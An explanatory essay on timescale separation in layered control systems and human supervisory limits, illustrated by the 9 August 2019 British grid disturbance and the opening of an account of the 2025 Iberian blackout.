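# Timescale separation in hierarchical control, and what it says about dividing authority between AI and people

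## How nested control loops work and why their speeds are kept apart

Hierarchical control means running a machine or process with several layers of controllers. The bottom layers act directly on the equipment, within milliseconds or seconds. The upper layers work over minutes, hours or days, and set targets and limits for the layers below. Power grids, airliners, chemical plants and robots all have this structure, and in most of them the bottom layers are automatic while people still run the upper ones. Engineers design each layer to settle much faster than the layer above it acts, which they call timescale separation.

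This arrangement suggests that, now that AI systems can do more of the work, they could run the fast loops while people run the slow ones. Whether the engineering supports that idea depends on why the loops run at different speeds and what goes wrong when they don't. Much of the answer comes from two short pieces of mathematics, one about nested loops and one about delay.

### Two loops in one car

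A control loop is a cycle that measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Cruise control, for example, measures a car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver has chosen, and opens or closes the throttle. The chosen speed is the loop's setpoint, and the car is the plant, which is the system being controlled. Every loop has a bandwidth, the highest frequency of change it can follow closely. If the driver raised and lowered the setpoint once a minute, the car's speed would follow, but it would hardly change if the driver did so once a second.

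Now put the car behind a lorry on a motorway, with a driver who keeps the gap constant using nothing but the cruise-control buttons. The driver looks at the gap, compares it with the gap they want, and taps the speed up or down. This is another loop, and it encloses the cruise control. The cruise control is the inner loop, the faster of the two, which follows a target that comes from outside. The driver is the outer loop and supplies the target. (An outer loop can also change the inner one's limits, such as a top speed, or its mode, the rule it is following at the time.)

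Suppose the lorry holds a steady speed. Let x be the number of metres by which the car is ahead of its proper place, and v its speed relative to the lorry. The cruise control moves v towards a commanded value v_c with a time constant τ, the time it needs to remove about 63% of the difference:

τ dv/dt = v_c − v

The driver commands a speed in proportion to the position error and opposite to it, v_c = −kx, where k measures how hard the driver reacts. Since dx/dt = v, the two rules combine into one equation:

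τ d²x/dt² + dx/dt + kx = 0

Substituting a solution of the form e^(st) gives the characteristic equation τs² + s + k = 0. Its damping ratio, 1/(2√(kτ)), determines the shape of the response. The car returns to its place without overshooting if the ratio is above 1, but overshoots and oscillates if it is below 1.

The damping ratio depends only on the product kτ. If the cruise control acted instantly, the error would obey dx/dt = −kx and decay with time constant 1/k. So kτ is the ratio of the inner loop's time constant to the outer loop's, and kτ = 0.1 means that the inner loop is ten times faster. The results below are for four values of kτ, in a car with τ = 2 seconds that starts at the lorry's speed but 5 metres too close to it.

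| kτ | Inner loop compared with outer | Damping ratio | First overshoot | Time until the error stays within 5% of its starting size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times faster | 1.58 | none | 56 s |
| 0.25 | 4 times faster | 1.00 | none | 19 s |
| 1 | equally fast | 0.50 | 16% | 11 s |
| 4 | 4 times slower | 0.25 | 44% | 11 s |

At 0.1 the gap opens smoothly, and the driver could ignore the cruise control's response time, since a calculation that leaves it out predicts 60 seconds when the actual time is 56. At 0.25 the car reaches the right gap as fast as it can without overshooting. At 1 it drops 0.8 metres too far back before settling at the right gap. At 4 it drops 2.2 metres too far back, then runs 1 metre too close, then drops 0.4 metres too far back, with each swing 44% the size of the one before.

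The last column shows that when the driver reacts four times as hard, going from kτ = 1 to kτ = 4, the swings die away no faster. Once kτ passes 0.25, they die away at the rate 1/(2τ), which doesn't depend on k. The inner loop alone sets that rate, and reacting harder only adds to the swinging.

Real loops behave worse than this model, which has only one lag and so stays stable however large k is. With a second lag of the same length, such as a sluggish throttle, the characteristic equation becomes s(τs + 1)² + k = 0. By a standard test, the loop is then stable only while kτ is below 2, so a driver with kτ = 4 would produce swings that grow.

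### The general result

The car is a special case. Write x for all the slow quantities in a system and z for all the fast ones:

dx/dt = f(x, z)

ε dz/dt = g(x, z)

The small number ε makes z fast. Setting it to zero turns the lower equation into g(x, z) = 0, which has a solution z = h(x), the value at which the fast part comes to rest for a given x. This leaves a smaller system, dx/dt = f(x, h(x)). In the car, h(x) is −kx and the smaller system is dx/dt = −kx. Mathematicians call this method singular perturbation, and a theorem of the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov justifies it. As ε shrinks towards zero, the behaviour of the full system approaches that of the smaller one over any finite time, after a brief initial transient in z. The theorem requires that h(x) be separate from any other solution, that z start near enough to be drawn towards it, and, above all, that the fast part settle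 there by itself when x is held fixed. For the conclusion to hold over unlimited time, the smaller system must also be stable.

The method depends on the inner loop being stable on its own. Suppose a wiring fault reverses the cruise control, so that it pushes the speed away from the setpoint: τ dv/dt = v − v_c. The resting value is still v = v_c, and the smaller system still predicts a smooth return to the proper gap. But the characteristic equation of the full system is now τs² − s − k = 0, which always has a positive root larger than 1/τ. The car's speed therefore diverges from the setpoint, and a faster inner loop makes it diverge sooner. The smaller system can't reveal this because it leaves out the fast part. Its behaviour therefore does not automatically carry over to the real system, a caution that *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) applies to the whole method.

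Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization*, worked out how slow an outer loop has to be. Their outer loops measure a plant and keep adjusting its input to reduce some quantity, such as the cost of running a network. They show that the speeds of the loops determine whether the system reaches its resting point, but not where that point is. Their bounds need only a few facts about the plant, chiefly how quickly it settles, and assume that it does settle, either on its own or because a fast controller already stabilizes it. They call this "first stabilize, then optimize".

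Separation is sufficient for stability, but not always necessary. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that bounds of this kind can be very conservative. *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation* (Bianchi and Dörfler, 2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, a loop of this type is stable without any separation, whatever the plant's time constant. The car example already suggested this, since at kτ = 4 the car swings badly but still settles. The advantage of a large gap in speed is that a designer can guarantee stability while knowing little more about the inner loop than that it is stable and roughly how fast it is.

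Few designers calculate ε. Most use a rule of thumb that each loop should be five to ten or more times faster than the one above it. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) recommends that lower controllers be at least five times faster than upper ones so that the layers don't interfere, and adds that when one coordinator oversees several subsystems, the slowest subsystem determines the coordinator's speed. In *Dynamic Modeling, Efficiency Analysis, and Hierarchical Control of Industrial Airborne Pulp Dryers* (2026), the loop that controls a fan's speed is at least five times faster than the loop that uses the fan to control airflow. Beard and McLain (2012), in *Autopilot Design*, teach a stricter version for small unmanned aircraft. The designer closes the innermost loop, assumes from then on that it follows commands perfectly, designs the next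 loop around it, and makes each new loop slower, "typically by a factor of 10 or more". Sometimes the gap comes from the physics of the system. In an electric motor, the current in the coils can change far more quickly than the speed of the heavy rotor, so a current loop inside a speed loop is faster without any effort by the designer, as *Robust Control Approaches for Minimizing the Bandwidth Ratio in Multi-Loop Control* (2022) explains.

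In the car, a factor of five gives a damping ratio of 1.12 and a factor of ten gives 1.58. Both are high enough to prevent overshoot, with some margin for the lags that the model leaves out. But this separation slows the outer loops, and the slowdown multiplies with each added loop. With a factor of ten at every step, the outermost of four nested loops is a thousand times slower than the innermost. If the innermost settles in a hundredth of a second, the outermost takes ten seconds, which is slow enough for a person to take part.

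### When a person is too slow

The car forgives a slow driver, since a gap that nobody corrects stays much as it is. Other plants have errors that grow. In the simplest case

dx/dt = ax + u

where a is positive and u is the correction. Left alone, the error doubles every 0.69/a seconds. Let a controller answer with u = −Kx, but only after a reaction delay θ, so that the correction at any moment depends on the error as it was θ seconds ago. With no delay, any K larger than a would do.

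With the delay, look for the edge of stability, where the error swings for ever without growing or shrinking, at some frequency ω. Putting x = e^(iωt) into the equation gives a = K cos ωθ and ω = K sin ωθ. Write φ for the angle ωθ. Dividing one relation by the other gives ω = a tan φ, and therefore

aθ = φ / tan φ

For every angle between zero and a right angle, tan φ is larger than φ, so the right-hand side is less than 1 and the stability limit for every K lies below aθ = 1. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, give the complete condition, which is that for a given gain K the loop is stable when the delay is shorter than arccos(a/K)/√(K² − a²) and unstable when it is longer. As K falls towards a, this threshold rises towards 1/a but never reaches it. If aθ is 1 or more, proportional feedback cannot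 stabilize the loop at any gain. The correction therefore has to arrive before the error has grown by a factor of about 2.7.

The task becomes delicate well before that limit. The gain can lie anywhere between a and 3.3a when aθ = 0.4, but only between a and 1.17a when aθ = 0.9, which leaves little room for error by a tired or startled person.

*Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites estimates of θ between 0.08 and 0.22 seconds for people balancing a stick on a fingertip. Allen and Jex tested the limit in *Visual-Motor Response of Crewmen During a Simulated 90-Day Space Mission*. Four men, sealed in a space-station simulator for 90 days, used a control stick to hold a line steady on a screen while a computer made the line more and more unstable. Each man lost control at an instability roughly equal to one divided by his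 own delay, as the criterion predicts, and the scores were repeatable to within about 7%. In another test, the men kept control while tracking an unpredictable signal for about two minutes at a time, with the instability fixed at a = 2 per second. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, aθ is 0.4, which people can manage.

The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, is a case on the other side. Its centre of lift was so far forward that any change in pitch tended to increase. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, gives its instability at the design point as 6 per second. A pitch error would double every 0.12 seconds, and with a pilot's delay of 0.2 seconds aθ is 1.2, so no gain would stabilise the aircraft. A pilot with the quickest reactions on record might in theory bring aθ below 1, but the actuators that move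 the control surfaces add about 0.05 seconds, and the pilot would have to react that quickly for the whole flight. The flight computer updated its pitch commands 40 times a second. If that interval is the only delay counted, aθ is 0.15. Even so, the designers could not meet the usual military requirements for robustness and had to ask for them to be relaxed. Whether a person could do the job can also change during a flight. On the landing approach, the X-29's instability was only about 1.5 per second, which by this criterion alone a person could control.

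Anyone can check the principle by balancing a stick on a fingertip. The equations are different, but the result has the same form. According to *Virtual stick balancing*, a person who reacts to the stick's angle and its rate of fall cannot balance one shorter than ¾gθ², where g is the acceleration of gravity and θ is the person's reaction delay. With a delay of 0.2 seconds the limit is 29 centimetres, so a person can balance a broom but not a pencil. In the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, the control engineer Stein (2003) counted most of the dangerous uses of automatic control as cases of this sort, with divergence rates "violent enough to elude manual control".

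A controller that knows its own delay and has a good model of the plant can get around part of the problem by predicting the plant's state when the correction takes effect and acting on that prediction. Kunisch and Rodrigues develop this remedy, and skilled people surely do something similar. But prediction depends on the model, and in an unstable plant a small forecast error grows during the delay just as any other error does. Better design doesn't remove the limit either if the delay is uncertain. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) reviews results for controllers that have to cope with every delay from zero up to some maximum. That maximum is finite for an unstable plant, whichever linear controller with fixed settings is used, but a stable plant has no maximum because it stays stable without any control.

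Slow supervision becomes possible once a fast inner loop has stopped the error from growing. The growth rate a is then zero, and the threshold becomes θ < π/(2K), so any delay θ is tolerable if the gain K is low enough. A person who needs ten minutes to notice, think and act can keep such a loop stable, provided they aim to remove well under 16% of the error per minute. The fast loop thus changes the kind of plant the person has to control. This guarantee lasts only as long as the fast loop works, and the person cannot take over its job by trying harder.

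### Why there are layers at all

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) offers a reason to use several control loops instead of a single fast and clever one. Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. Such systems have separate timescales even before anyone designs controls for them. One of Simon's examples is a building whose rooms have thick walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If heat passes through a partition a hundred times as easily as through a wall, the cubicles in a room reach a common temperature about a hundred times sooner than the rooms do. The rooms' temperatures change almost independently over an hour, and over a week each room affects the others only through its average temperature. Someone managing the whole building can therefore act slowly,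 using only these averages, and lose very little.

*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) instead explains layering by the limits of a system's components. It argues that each component must trade speed against accuracy, but that a system combining different kinds of layers can be both fast and accurate. In its typical system, the top layer sets goals slowly and flexibly, the middle layer plans a path to them, and the bottom layer keeps the machine on that path with fast, simple and rigid feedback rules. The paper identifies this pattern in spacecraft guidance, the nervous system and the power grid, where economic dispatch sits above two layers of frequency control.

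A small model in their paper shows how. A controller has to hold a quantity at zero against disturbances of size up to 1, and its commands travel along a channel that is either quick and coarse or slow and fine. In the simplest version, a net delay of T steps and a channel of R bits per step give a worst-case error of T + 1/(2^R − 1). Suppose that each extra bit adds one step of delay. The worst-case error is then 1 + 1 = 2 for a one-bit channel and 5 + 1/31, or about 5.03, for a five-bit channel, so the coarse channel is much better against unexpected disturbances. If the controller can see the disturbance five steps ahead, the delay no longer adds to the error, which falls to 1 for the coarse channel and 0.03 for the fine one. A system that meets both kinds of disturbance therefore does best with both kinds of channel. Human nerves fit this prediction. The optic nerve, which gives advance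 warning, has about a million thin, slow fibres, while the nerve that senses head movements has about 20,000 thick, fast ones.

The paper also describes an experiment in which people steered along a winding trail on a screen while a motor in the steering wheel imitated bumps. The errors people made with bumps and bends together resembled the sum of their errors with each alone, as they should if reflexes and vision work as separate layers. This evidence is only suggestive, because the correlation was 0.57 and failing to find a significant difference between two quantities does not show that they are equal. Matni and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for deciding how many layers a system should have or what should pass between them. They add that layering would have lost its advantage if the trail had forced riders to change their plan faster than vision could supply a new one.

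Layers are useful only if the people who design one can ignore most of what happens in the others. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a contract, in which each layer guarantees a certain behaviour on the assumption that its surroundings behave in a certain way. The layer that plans a robot's route can leave out the motors' fast dynamics because the layer below is guaranteed to handle them. In an example from Matni and colleagues, if the feedback layer can keep a robot within 0.05 units of any reasonable path, the planner can allow for the error by keeping its paths 0.05 units inside the boundary. But the guarantee depends on the contract's assumption. If the planner's commands or the operating conditions fall outside the agreed range, the guarantee no longer holds, and the planner's simplified model will not show this.

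If layers exist because flexible thinking is slow, a computer that could plan as quickly as a reflex acts would have much less need for them. Simon's reason would still apply, because a building with thick walls warms and cools slowly whatever controls the heating.

### Supervision and two kinds of authority

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, named the human side of this arrangement "supervisory control." In the 1960s he and William Ferrell studied how a person on Earth might operate a mechanical arm on the Moon, when a signal takes about two and a half seconds to go there and back. Operators facing such a delay tended to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then make another. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer at the far end to close the fast loop there, so that the person could send it goals instead of movements. Sheridan later defined supervisory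 control as a person giving a computer instructions from time to time and receiving information back, while the computer itself runs a loop through its own sensors and actuators.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring what happens, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the experience. Planning, teaching and learning can mostly take place before or after the event, and a person can spend a week on them. The time available for intervening depends on how fast the plant changes, so an arrangement that suits people in the other four jobs can still leave them unable to intervene in time.

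Authority can mean two things here. Control authority is how far a controller can physically move the plant, as set by limits such as the greatest braking force, the full travel of a rudder or the output of a generator. Decision authority is the standing to decide, together with the duty to answer for the decision. The cruise control has a good deal of control authority over the car but no decision authority, while the driver's employer, who may have set a minimum gap, has decision authority but no control authority. We can't use the mathematics of loops to determine who should have the standing to decide, but we can use it to work out how much a decision can still achieve by the time somebody makes it.

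Suppose the correction u applied to the unstable plant can be no larger than U. Once the error exceeds U/a, even the largest correction is too weak to stop it from growing. An error that starts at x₀ and grows unchecked for a time t reaches x₀e^(at). A supervisor who needs a time t to notice a fault and act on it (their intervention time) can therefore rescue the plant only if the initial error was smaller than (U/a)e^(−at). With an intervention time of one second, this limit is about 14% of an instant controller's limit when a = 2 per second, and about 0.25% at the X-29's 6 per second. The supervisor has the same decision authority and the same actuators in both cases.

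## A power grid after a sudden loss of generation: the British disturbance of 9 August 2019

At 4.52 pm on Friday 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line north of London. Within 76 seconds, automatic equipment had cut off more than a million customers in England, Wales and part of Scotland. The grid was back to normal in five minutes and everyone had power again within 45, but rail delays lasted into Sunday. The Electricity System Operator (ESO), the company that then balanced the British grid, describes the event in detail in its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), as does the energy regulator, Ofgem, in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020).

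Most of the layers that acted that afternoon respond to a single number. Alternating current in Britain has a frequency of 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz (Hz). It falls when customers use more power than generators supply, and rises when they use less. The frequency is nearly the same everywhere on the grid, so a device in Cornwall can detect a shortage that began off Yorkshire. (Voltage varies from place to place and has its own controls.)

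According to *Rethinking Frequency Control in Power Systems* (Kërçi, Vaca and colleagues, 2026), frequency control has kept much the same structure since the late 1920s, with each level roughly ten times slower than the one below. The table adds layers faster and slower than these.

| Layer | What it measures | What it moves | How fast | Does a person decide at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Current, voltage or frequency at one point | A circuit breaker | Under 0.1 s for a fault on a major line | No |
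| Inertia | Nothing | Energy stored in spinning rotors | At once | No |
| Primary (droop) control | Frequency at the generator or battery | That machine's output | Full effect in 10 to 30 s | No |
| Secondary control | Frequency, and often flows to neighbouring grids | Setpoints of chosen generators | 30 s to 15 min | In some grids |
| Dispatch | Demand, output and remaining reserves | Output of individual power stations | Minutes to an hour | Yes |
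| Day-ahead commitment | Forecasts of demand, wind and sun | Which stations will be running | Hours to a day | Yes |
| Outage planning | Maintenance needs and expected risks | Which lines and stations are out of service | Days to months | Yes |

### The first second

The lightning caused a short circuit on the line between Eaton Socon and Wymondley. Protection relays are devices that open a circuit breaker when a measurement crosses a set threshold. They disconnected one end of the line after 70 milliseconds and the other after 74, both within the 80-millisecond limit. Another automatic system reconnected the line 20 seconds later. Two other lines had tripped and reconnected in the same way that afternoon, with no effect on customers.

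A different kind of relay also shut down some small generators on local networks. These generators have to shut down if they become isolated from the main grid, because they could make the local network unsafe. Their relays can't detect isolation directly, so they react to signs of it, such as a jump in the timing of the voltage wave ("vector shift") or a rapid change in frequency. A lightning fault can produce the same signs. About 150 megawatts (MW) of small generation shut down because relays detected a vector shift, as the ESO expected.

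Then two large power stations failed. Output from Hornsea, a wind farm 120 km off the Yorkshire coast, fell from 799 MW to 62 MW in about a tenth of a second. Its control system on shore responded correctly to the dip in voltage, but the controllers in the turbines did not, and together the two became unstable. The report by its operator, Ørsted, in ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), shows voltage in the wind farm's cables falling from 34 to 20 kilovolts while the turbines were still set to deliver full power. Delivering full power at 20 kilovolts takes 1.7 times the normal current, so the turbines' own protection shut them down. A smaller oscillation had appeared ten minutes earlier and died away. The manufacturer had already written a software update to improve the control system, and Ørsted had planned to install it on 13 August.

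At Little Barford, a gas-fired station in Bedfordshire, the readings from three speed sensors on the steam turbine differed by more than the control system allowed, so the system stopped the turbine. This removed another 244 MW of generation. Ofgem's report gives no root cause for the discrepancy.

What happened next depended on inertia. Large generators that turn in step with the grid store kinetic energy in their rotors. When supply falls short by an amount ΔP, the rotors make up the difference from this energy and slow down, which lowers the frequency. The stored energy E is proportional to the square of the frequency, so near the normal frequency f₀ the rotors give up 2E/f₀ of energy for each hertz they lose. Equating the rate at which they lose energy with the shortfall gives

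df/dt = −f₀ΔP / (2E)

If a 50 Hz grid that stores 200 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy loses 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of generation, its frequency falls at 50 × 1 / (2 × 200) = 0.125 Hz per second. If nothing else responded, it would reach 48.8 Hz, where Britain starts to cut off customers, in 9.6 seconds. Inertia slows the fall, which gives the control loops time to act, but it has no setpoint and never brings the frequency back.

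The British grid was storing about 210 gigawatt-seconds that afternoon. By the same formula, the combined 981 MW loss of Hornsea and the steam turbine would have lowered the frequency at 0.117 Hz per second. Losing the 150 MW of small generators raised the calculated rate to 0.135, above the 0.125 at which relays on many older small generators were set to shut them down. About another 350 MW disconnected, bringing the total loss to 1,481 MW and the calculated rate to 0.176 Hz per second. With no further response, customers would have started losing power in under seven seconds.

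The relays worked as their owners had set them, but they formed a feedback loop with the wrong sign, like the cruise control with reversed wiring. When the frequency fell faster, they disconnected more generation, which made the frequency fall faster still.

### Droop control and its limits

Primary control is local and automatic. A participating generator measures the frequency at its own terminals and raises its output in proportion to the shortfall. The generator's droop is the percentage fall in frequency that would move its output through its whole range. Kërçi and colleagues give 4 to 5% as the usual setting.

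Consider a 500 MW generator with a droop of 4%. Since 4% of 50 Hz is 2 Hz, its extra output is

ΔP = 500 MW × (50 − f) / 2

At 49.5 Hz the generator supplies an extra 125 MW, provided it was running at 375 MW or less beforehand. If it had been running at 450 MW, it could add only 50 MW, whatever its droop setting. So someone has to arrange the spare capacity in advance and pay for it.

Eight such generators, each with 125 MW to spare, could replace a loss of 1,000 MW. The frequency would then settle at 49.5 Hz. Droop alone could not return it to 50 Hz, because the formula gives no extra output at that frequency. If the loss were 1,481 MW, all eight generators would reach their maximum output and the frequency would keep falling.

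Something close to this happened on 9 August. The ESO was holding 1,022 MW of primary response, including batteries, enough for a loss of 1,000 MW. The response delivered at least 650 MW within about ten seconds and 900 MW within about thirty. The frequency stopped falling at 49.1 Hz, 25 seconds after the lightning, even though the response was much smaller than the loss. Lower demand probably accounts for most of the difference, because some motors use less power as the frequency drops. The ESO estimates that this saves about 350 MW at 49.5 Hz. If the saving is proportional to the drop in frequency, it would be about 630 MW at 49.1 Hz, which together with nearly 900 MW of response roughly balances the loss.

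Some providers delivered less than they promised. The ESO found that 89% of the primary response it could check performed as expected. Ofgem put the shortfall at 17% and criticised the ESO's monitoring of providers, but did not think full delivery would have kept everyone's power on.

A comparison with 1 July suggests that the layers worked for losses of the size they were meant to cover. That morning a cable importing 1,000 MW from Belgium failed when the grid was storing 201 gigawatt-seconds. The formula gives a fall of 0.124 Hz per second, just below the relay setting, and the frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz.

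The frequency had recovered to 49.2 Hz after 45 seconds. But the steam turbine at Little Barford had stopped, so steam pressure was building up in the pipework, and just before the end of the first minute one of the two gas turbines shut down automatically. That removed another 210 MW when the response was already fully used. At 49 Hz more small generators disconnected, some probably because they still had settings that their owners had been required to change years before. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, 76 seconds after the lightning strike.

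### Who loses power

When the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, relays in local substations began to disconnect customers. The British scheme, called low frequency demand disconnection, quickly cuts off some customers to prevent the whole grid from failing. It has nine stages, each triggered at a lower frequency than the last, and can remove up to 60% of demand in England and Wales. Only the first stage operated. The frequency was back above 48.8 Hz within a fifth of a second and kept rising.

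Local network companies had selected those customers beforehand by assigning substations to the stages. Ofgem found that their methods were quite different, and that some had given more thought than others to what lay in each area. A relay disconnects everything its substation feeds, so it usually can't spare a particular building. The first stage included two hospitals and Newcastle airport, whose backup generators started. Three days later the airport asked for protected status, which it then received. In southern Scotland the first stage should have started only when the frequency fell to 48.5 Hz, but an incorrect setting cut off about 23,000 customers at 48.8 Hz.

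The load shedding was also much less effective than it looked. The relays disconnected 931 MW of demand by the ESO's count, but according to its simulation about 580 MW of small generation was lost at the same moment, much of it perhaps on the same circuits. The net relief was only about 350 MW. Some of the generators that the scheme disconnected had been under contract to support the frequency.

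### The control room

Secondary control brings the frequency back to 50 Hz and frees the primary response for the next emergency. In many countries a central computer does this by sending generators new setpoints, an arrangement called automatic generation control. In Britain on 9 August, engineers in the control room did it by instruction. (British "secondary response" is something else, an automatic local service that must reach full output within 30 seconds and hold it for 30 minutes.)

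The engineers began calling for reserve power in the first minute or so, but their fastest service takes up to two minutes to deliver and others take up to 20, so load shedding began before most of this power could arrive. According to the ESO's timeline, the engineers sent the main round of instructions to generators at 16:54:20, half a minute after customers had lost power. At 16:56 the control room first heard from a local network company that customers were off. By 16:57:15 the engineers had ordered an extra 1,240 MW, from sources including pumped-storage hydro stations in Wales, and the frequency was back at 50 Hz.

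Staff at Little Barford did make one quick decision. About a minute and a half after the lightning, they shut down the second gas turbine by hand because they judged the steam pressure unsafe, and the grid lost another 187 MW. It was right that they had this authority, since operators in the control room could not see the pressure in the plant's pipes. But the decision shows that a manual action, like a relay, can protect one machine at the grid's expense.

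Reconnecting customers was deliberately slower. Every reconnected district adds demand, so the rules reserve the decision for the ESO, which telephoned the network companies one by one between 16:58 and 17:16. Two companies in the UK Power Networks group had already reconnected some customers without permission. Ofgem traced this to the configuration of their operational systems and warned that reconnecting early could have endangered the recovery. The grid had by then recovered enough to absorb the extra demand.

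Some engineers now question whether grids need this middle layer. Kërçi and colleagues propose removing secondary control and the slower reserves behind it, and relying on stronger primary control for the first five minutes and a fast electricity market after that. They point out that Ireland already manages without automatic generation control. They also compared two hours on the Tasmanian grid, one with an undersea cable providing primary control and one without. Automatic generation control was running in both, and the frequency was far steadier in the hour with the cable's primary control. The hours were at different times of day, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Their proposal removes the middle loop but still keeps the fast and slow loops separate.

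### What people had already decided

Dispatchers and planners had little influence on those 76 seconds while they lasted. Their earlier decisions had a great deal.

The most important was the size of loss to prepare for. British security standards required the ESO to cover the largest loss that any single event could cause, which that afternoon was 1,000 MW. The ESO counted Hornsea, Little Barford and the vector-shift losses as three separate events that coincided, and therefore as outside the standard. Holding enough response for several such losses would have cost about £200 million a year, by its estimate, and adjusting the rest of the system to match would probably have cost several billion more.

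The ESO called the coincidence extremely rare, but Ofgem's findings make it look less like pure bad luck. The regulator found that a fault on both circuits of another line, serving power stations at Saltend near Hull, could have removed at least 1,600 MW once the small generators had tripped. The ESO knew that line faults could disconnect small generators, but it covered the combined loss only when the risk was unusually high or the cost seemed justified.

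Inertia also depended on planning, because engineers choose which power stations will run partly so that the largest expected loss will not trip the 0.125 Hz per second relays. They can add spinning generators or reduce the possible loss. The ESO estimates that adding generators costs about ten times as much, so on 9 August it had limited the Saltend stations to 969 MW. Here an outer loop, the planning, sets a limit so that a fast loop, the relays, does no harm. But with 210 gigawatt-seconds stored, the relays would trip at a loss of about 1,050 MW, only 5% above the 1,000 MW that the ESO was covering. Ofgem considered the margin narrow, particularly because part of the inertia estimate was based on eight events from 2016 and 2017.

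The relay setting came from a decision made years earlier. The industry had spent five years moving small generators to a threshold of 1 Hz per second, but generators totalling about 2 GW still had the old setting.

The ESO's severe-weather policy also allows planners to run the grid more cautiously by cancelling maintenance on power lines, returning lines to service early or running extra power stations. They did not use it because the official warnings were at the lowest level. A forecast that put East Anglia at the highest risk of lightning arrived at 16:44, eight minutes before the strike, which was far too late for these measures.

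### Why the trains took longer

The worst disruption came from a protection setting on trains. About 60 trains of two related types, running north of London, shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, although the overhead lines still had power. The manufacturer, Siemens, had relied on a note in a European standard that permits a train to disconnect at that frequency. Under Siemens's own specification, the trains were supposed to keep running for short periods down to 48.5 Hz.

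Drivers restarted about half of the stopped trains by rebooting them, which took ten minutes. On the other 30 or so, a software update had removed the driver's ability to clear this kind of shutdown. Each of those needed a technician with a laptop, and only 17 technicians were available at first for trains scattered across the network. The train company evacuated 23 trains. King's Cross and St Pancras closed for several hours because of overcrowding, and the railway cancelled 371 services outright.

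The frequency had been below 49 Hz for 16 seconds. Disconnecting a train for that long would have done little harm if it had then restarted by itself. But the software turned a brief automatic action into a fault that only a specialist could clear. Few specialists were available, and passengers had to wait for one to reach their train.

### What changed

Ørsted installed its software update the next day. Siemens began work on an update that would let the trains recover by themselves once the frequency rose above 49.5 Hz. The owners of Hornsea and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million into an energy-industry redress fund, and the two network companies that had reconnected customers early paid £1.5 million between them. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a joint review by government, the regulator and industry, called for faster replacement of the relay settings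 and a review of load shedding.

The ESO and its successor, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), also began publishing a yearly assessment of frequency risks and the cost of reducing them, for Ofgem to approve. These assessments have let the grid run with less inertia, because batteries can now respond very quickly. The minimum inertia has fallen from 140 gigawatt-seconds to 120, and in May 2026 Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) approved a further cut to 102 in stages, along with another 200 MW of fast response.

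With 102 gigawatt-seconds of inertia, a loss of 1 GW lowers the frequency at 0.245 Hz per second, so it reaches 48.8 Hz in less than five seconds if nothing responds. Under the old relay setting, small generators would have started disconnecting after any loss above 510 MW; with a setting of 1 Hz per second, that threshold is about 4 GW. The grid has therefore replaced physical delay with faster automatic control, and now depends more on that control working.

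The safety of the exchange remains partly a matter of trust. NESO estimates that the extra response will reduce falls below 49.2 Hz from one every 7.3 years to one every 23 years. Yet Ofgem's decision also describes the new minimum with the extra response as giving the same protection as the old minimum without it, and the two statements can't both be right. Ofgem had refused the plan in December 2025. In *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, an independent opinion requested by Ofgem, the engineer Bell (2026) supported running with less inertia but found the evidence too unclear to give people full confidence in the level of risk. Bell also questioned whether load shedding would still prevent a collapse on a grid with low inertia and many small generators, since shedding load disconnects those generators too.

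NESO does not pay to cover every combination of simultaneous losses, because doing so would double its spending on fast response. Simultaneous losses like those in 2019 could still cut customers off if they were large enough, and Ofgem has accepted that risk on customers' behalf.

Even the yearly review has fallen behind. NESO opened consultation on the 2025 edition in March 2025, and approval took almost fifteen months. According to Ofgem's *SQSS FRCR 2026 Authority Decision* (2026), the 2026 edition could not have appeared before December, three months before the next was due. Ofgem therefore let NESO skip it.

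## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025: voltage that rose faster than people could act

At 12.33 pm on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain. The trouble began when voltage rose in south-west Spain until generators disconnected to protect themselves, and every disconnection pushed the voltage higher. The British disturbance of 2019, by contrast, began with a shortage of power, which made the frequency fall.

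ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. The panel published its final report in March 2026, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the main findings. The panel describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years, and the first of its kind because overvoltage caused it.

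### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Spain's main lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), but the actual voltage differs from one substation to the next, so a generator in the north can do little about high voltage in the south.

Engineers control voltage through reactive power. Coils and capacitors on an alternating-current grid take in energy during one part of each cycle and return it during another, so on average they use none. Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), describes this exchange. By convention, capacitors produce it and coils absorb it. As Bialek explains in *Iberian blackout*, producing reactive power raises the voltage nearby and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

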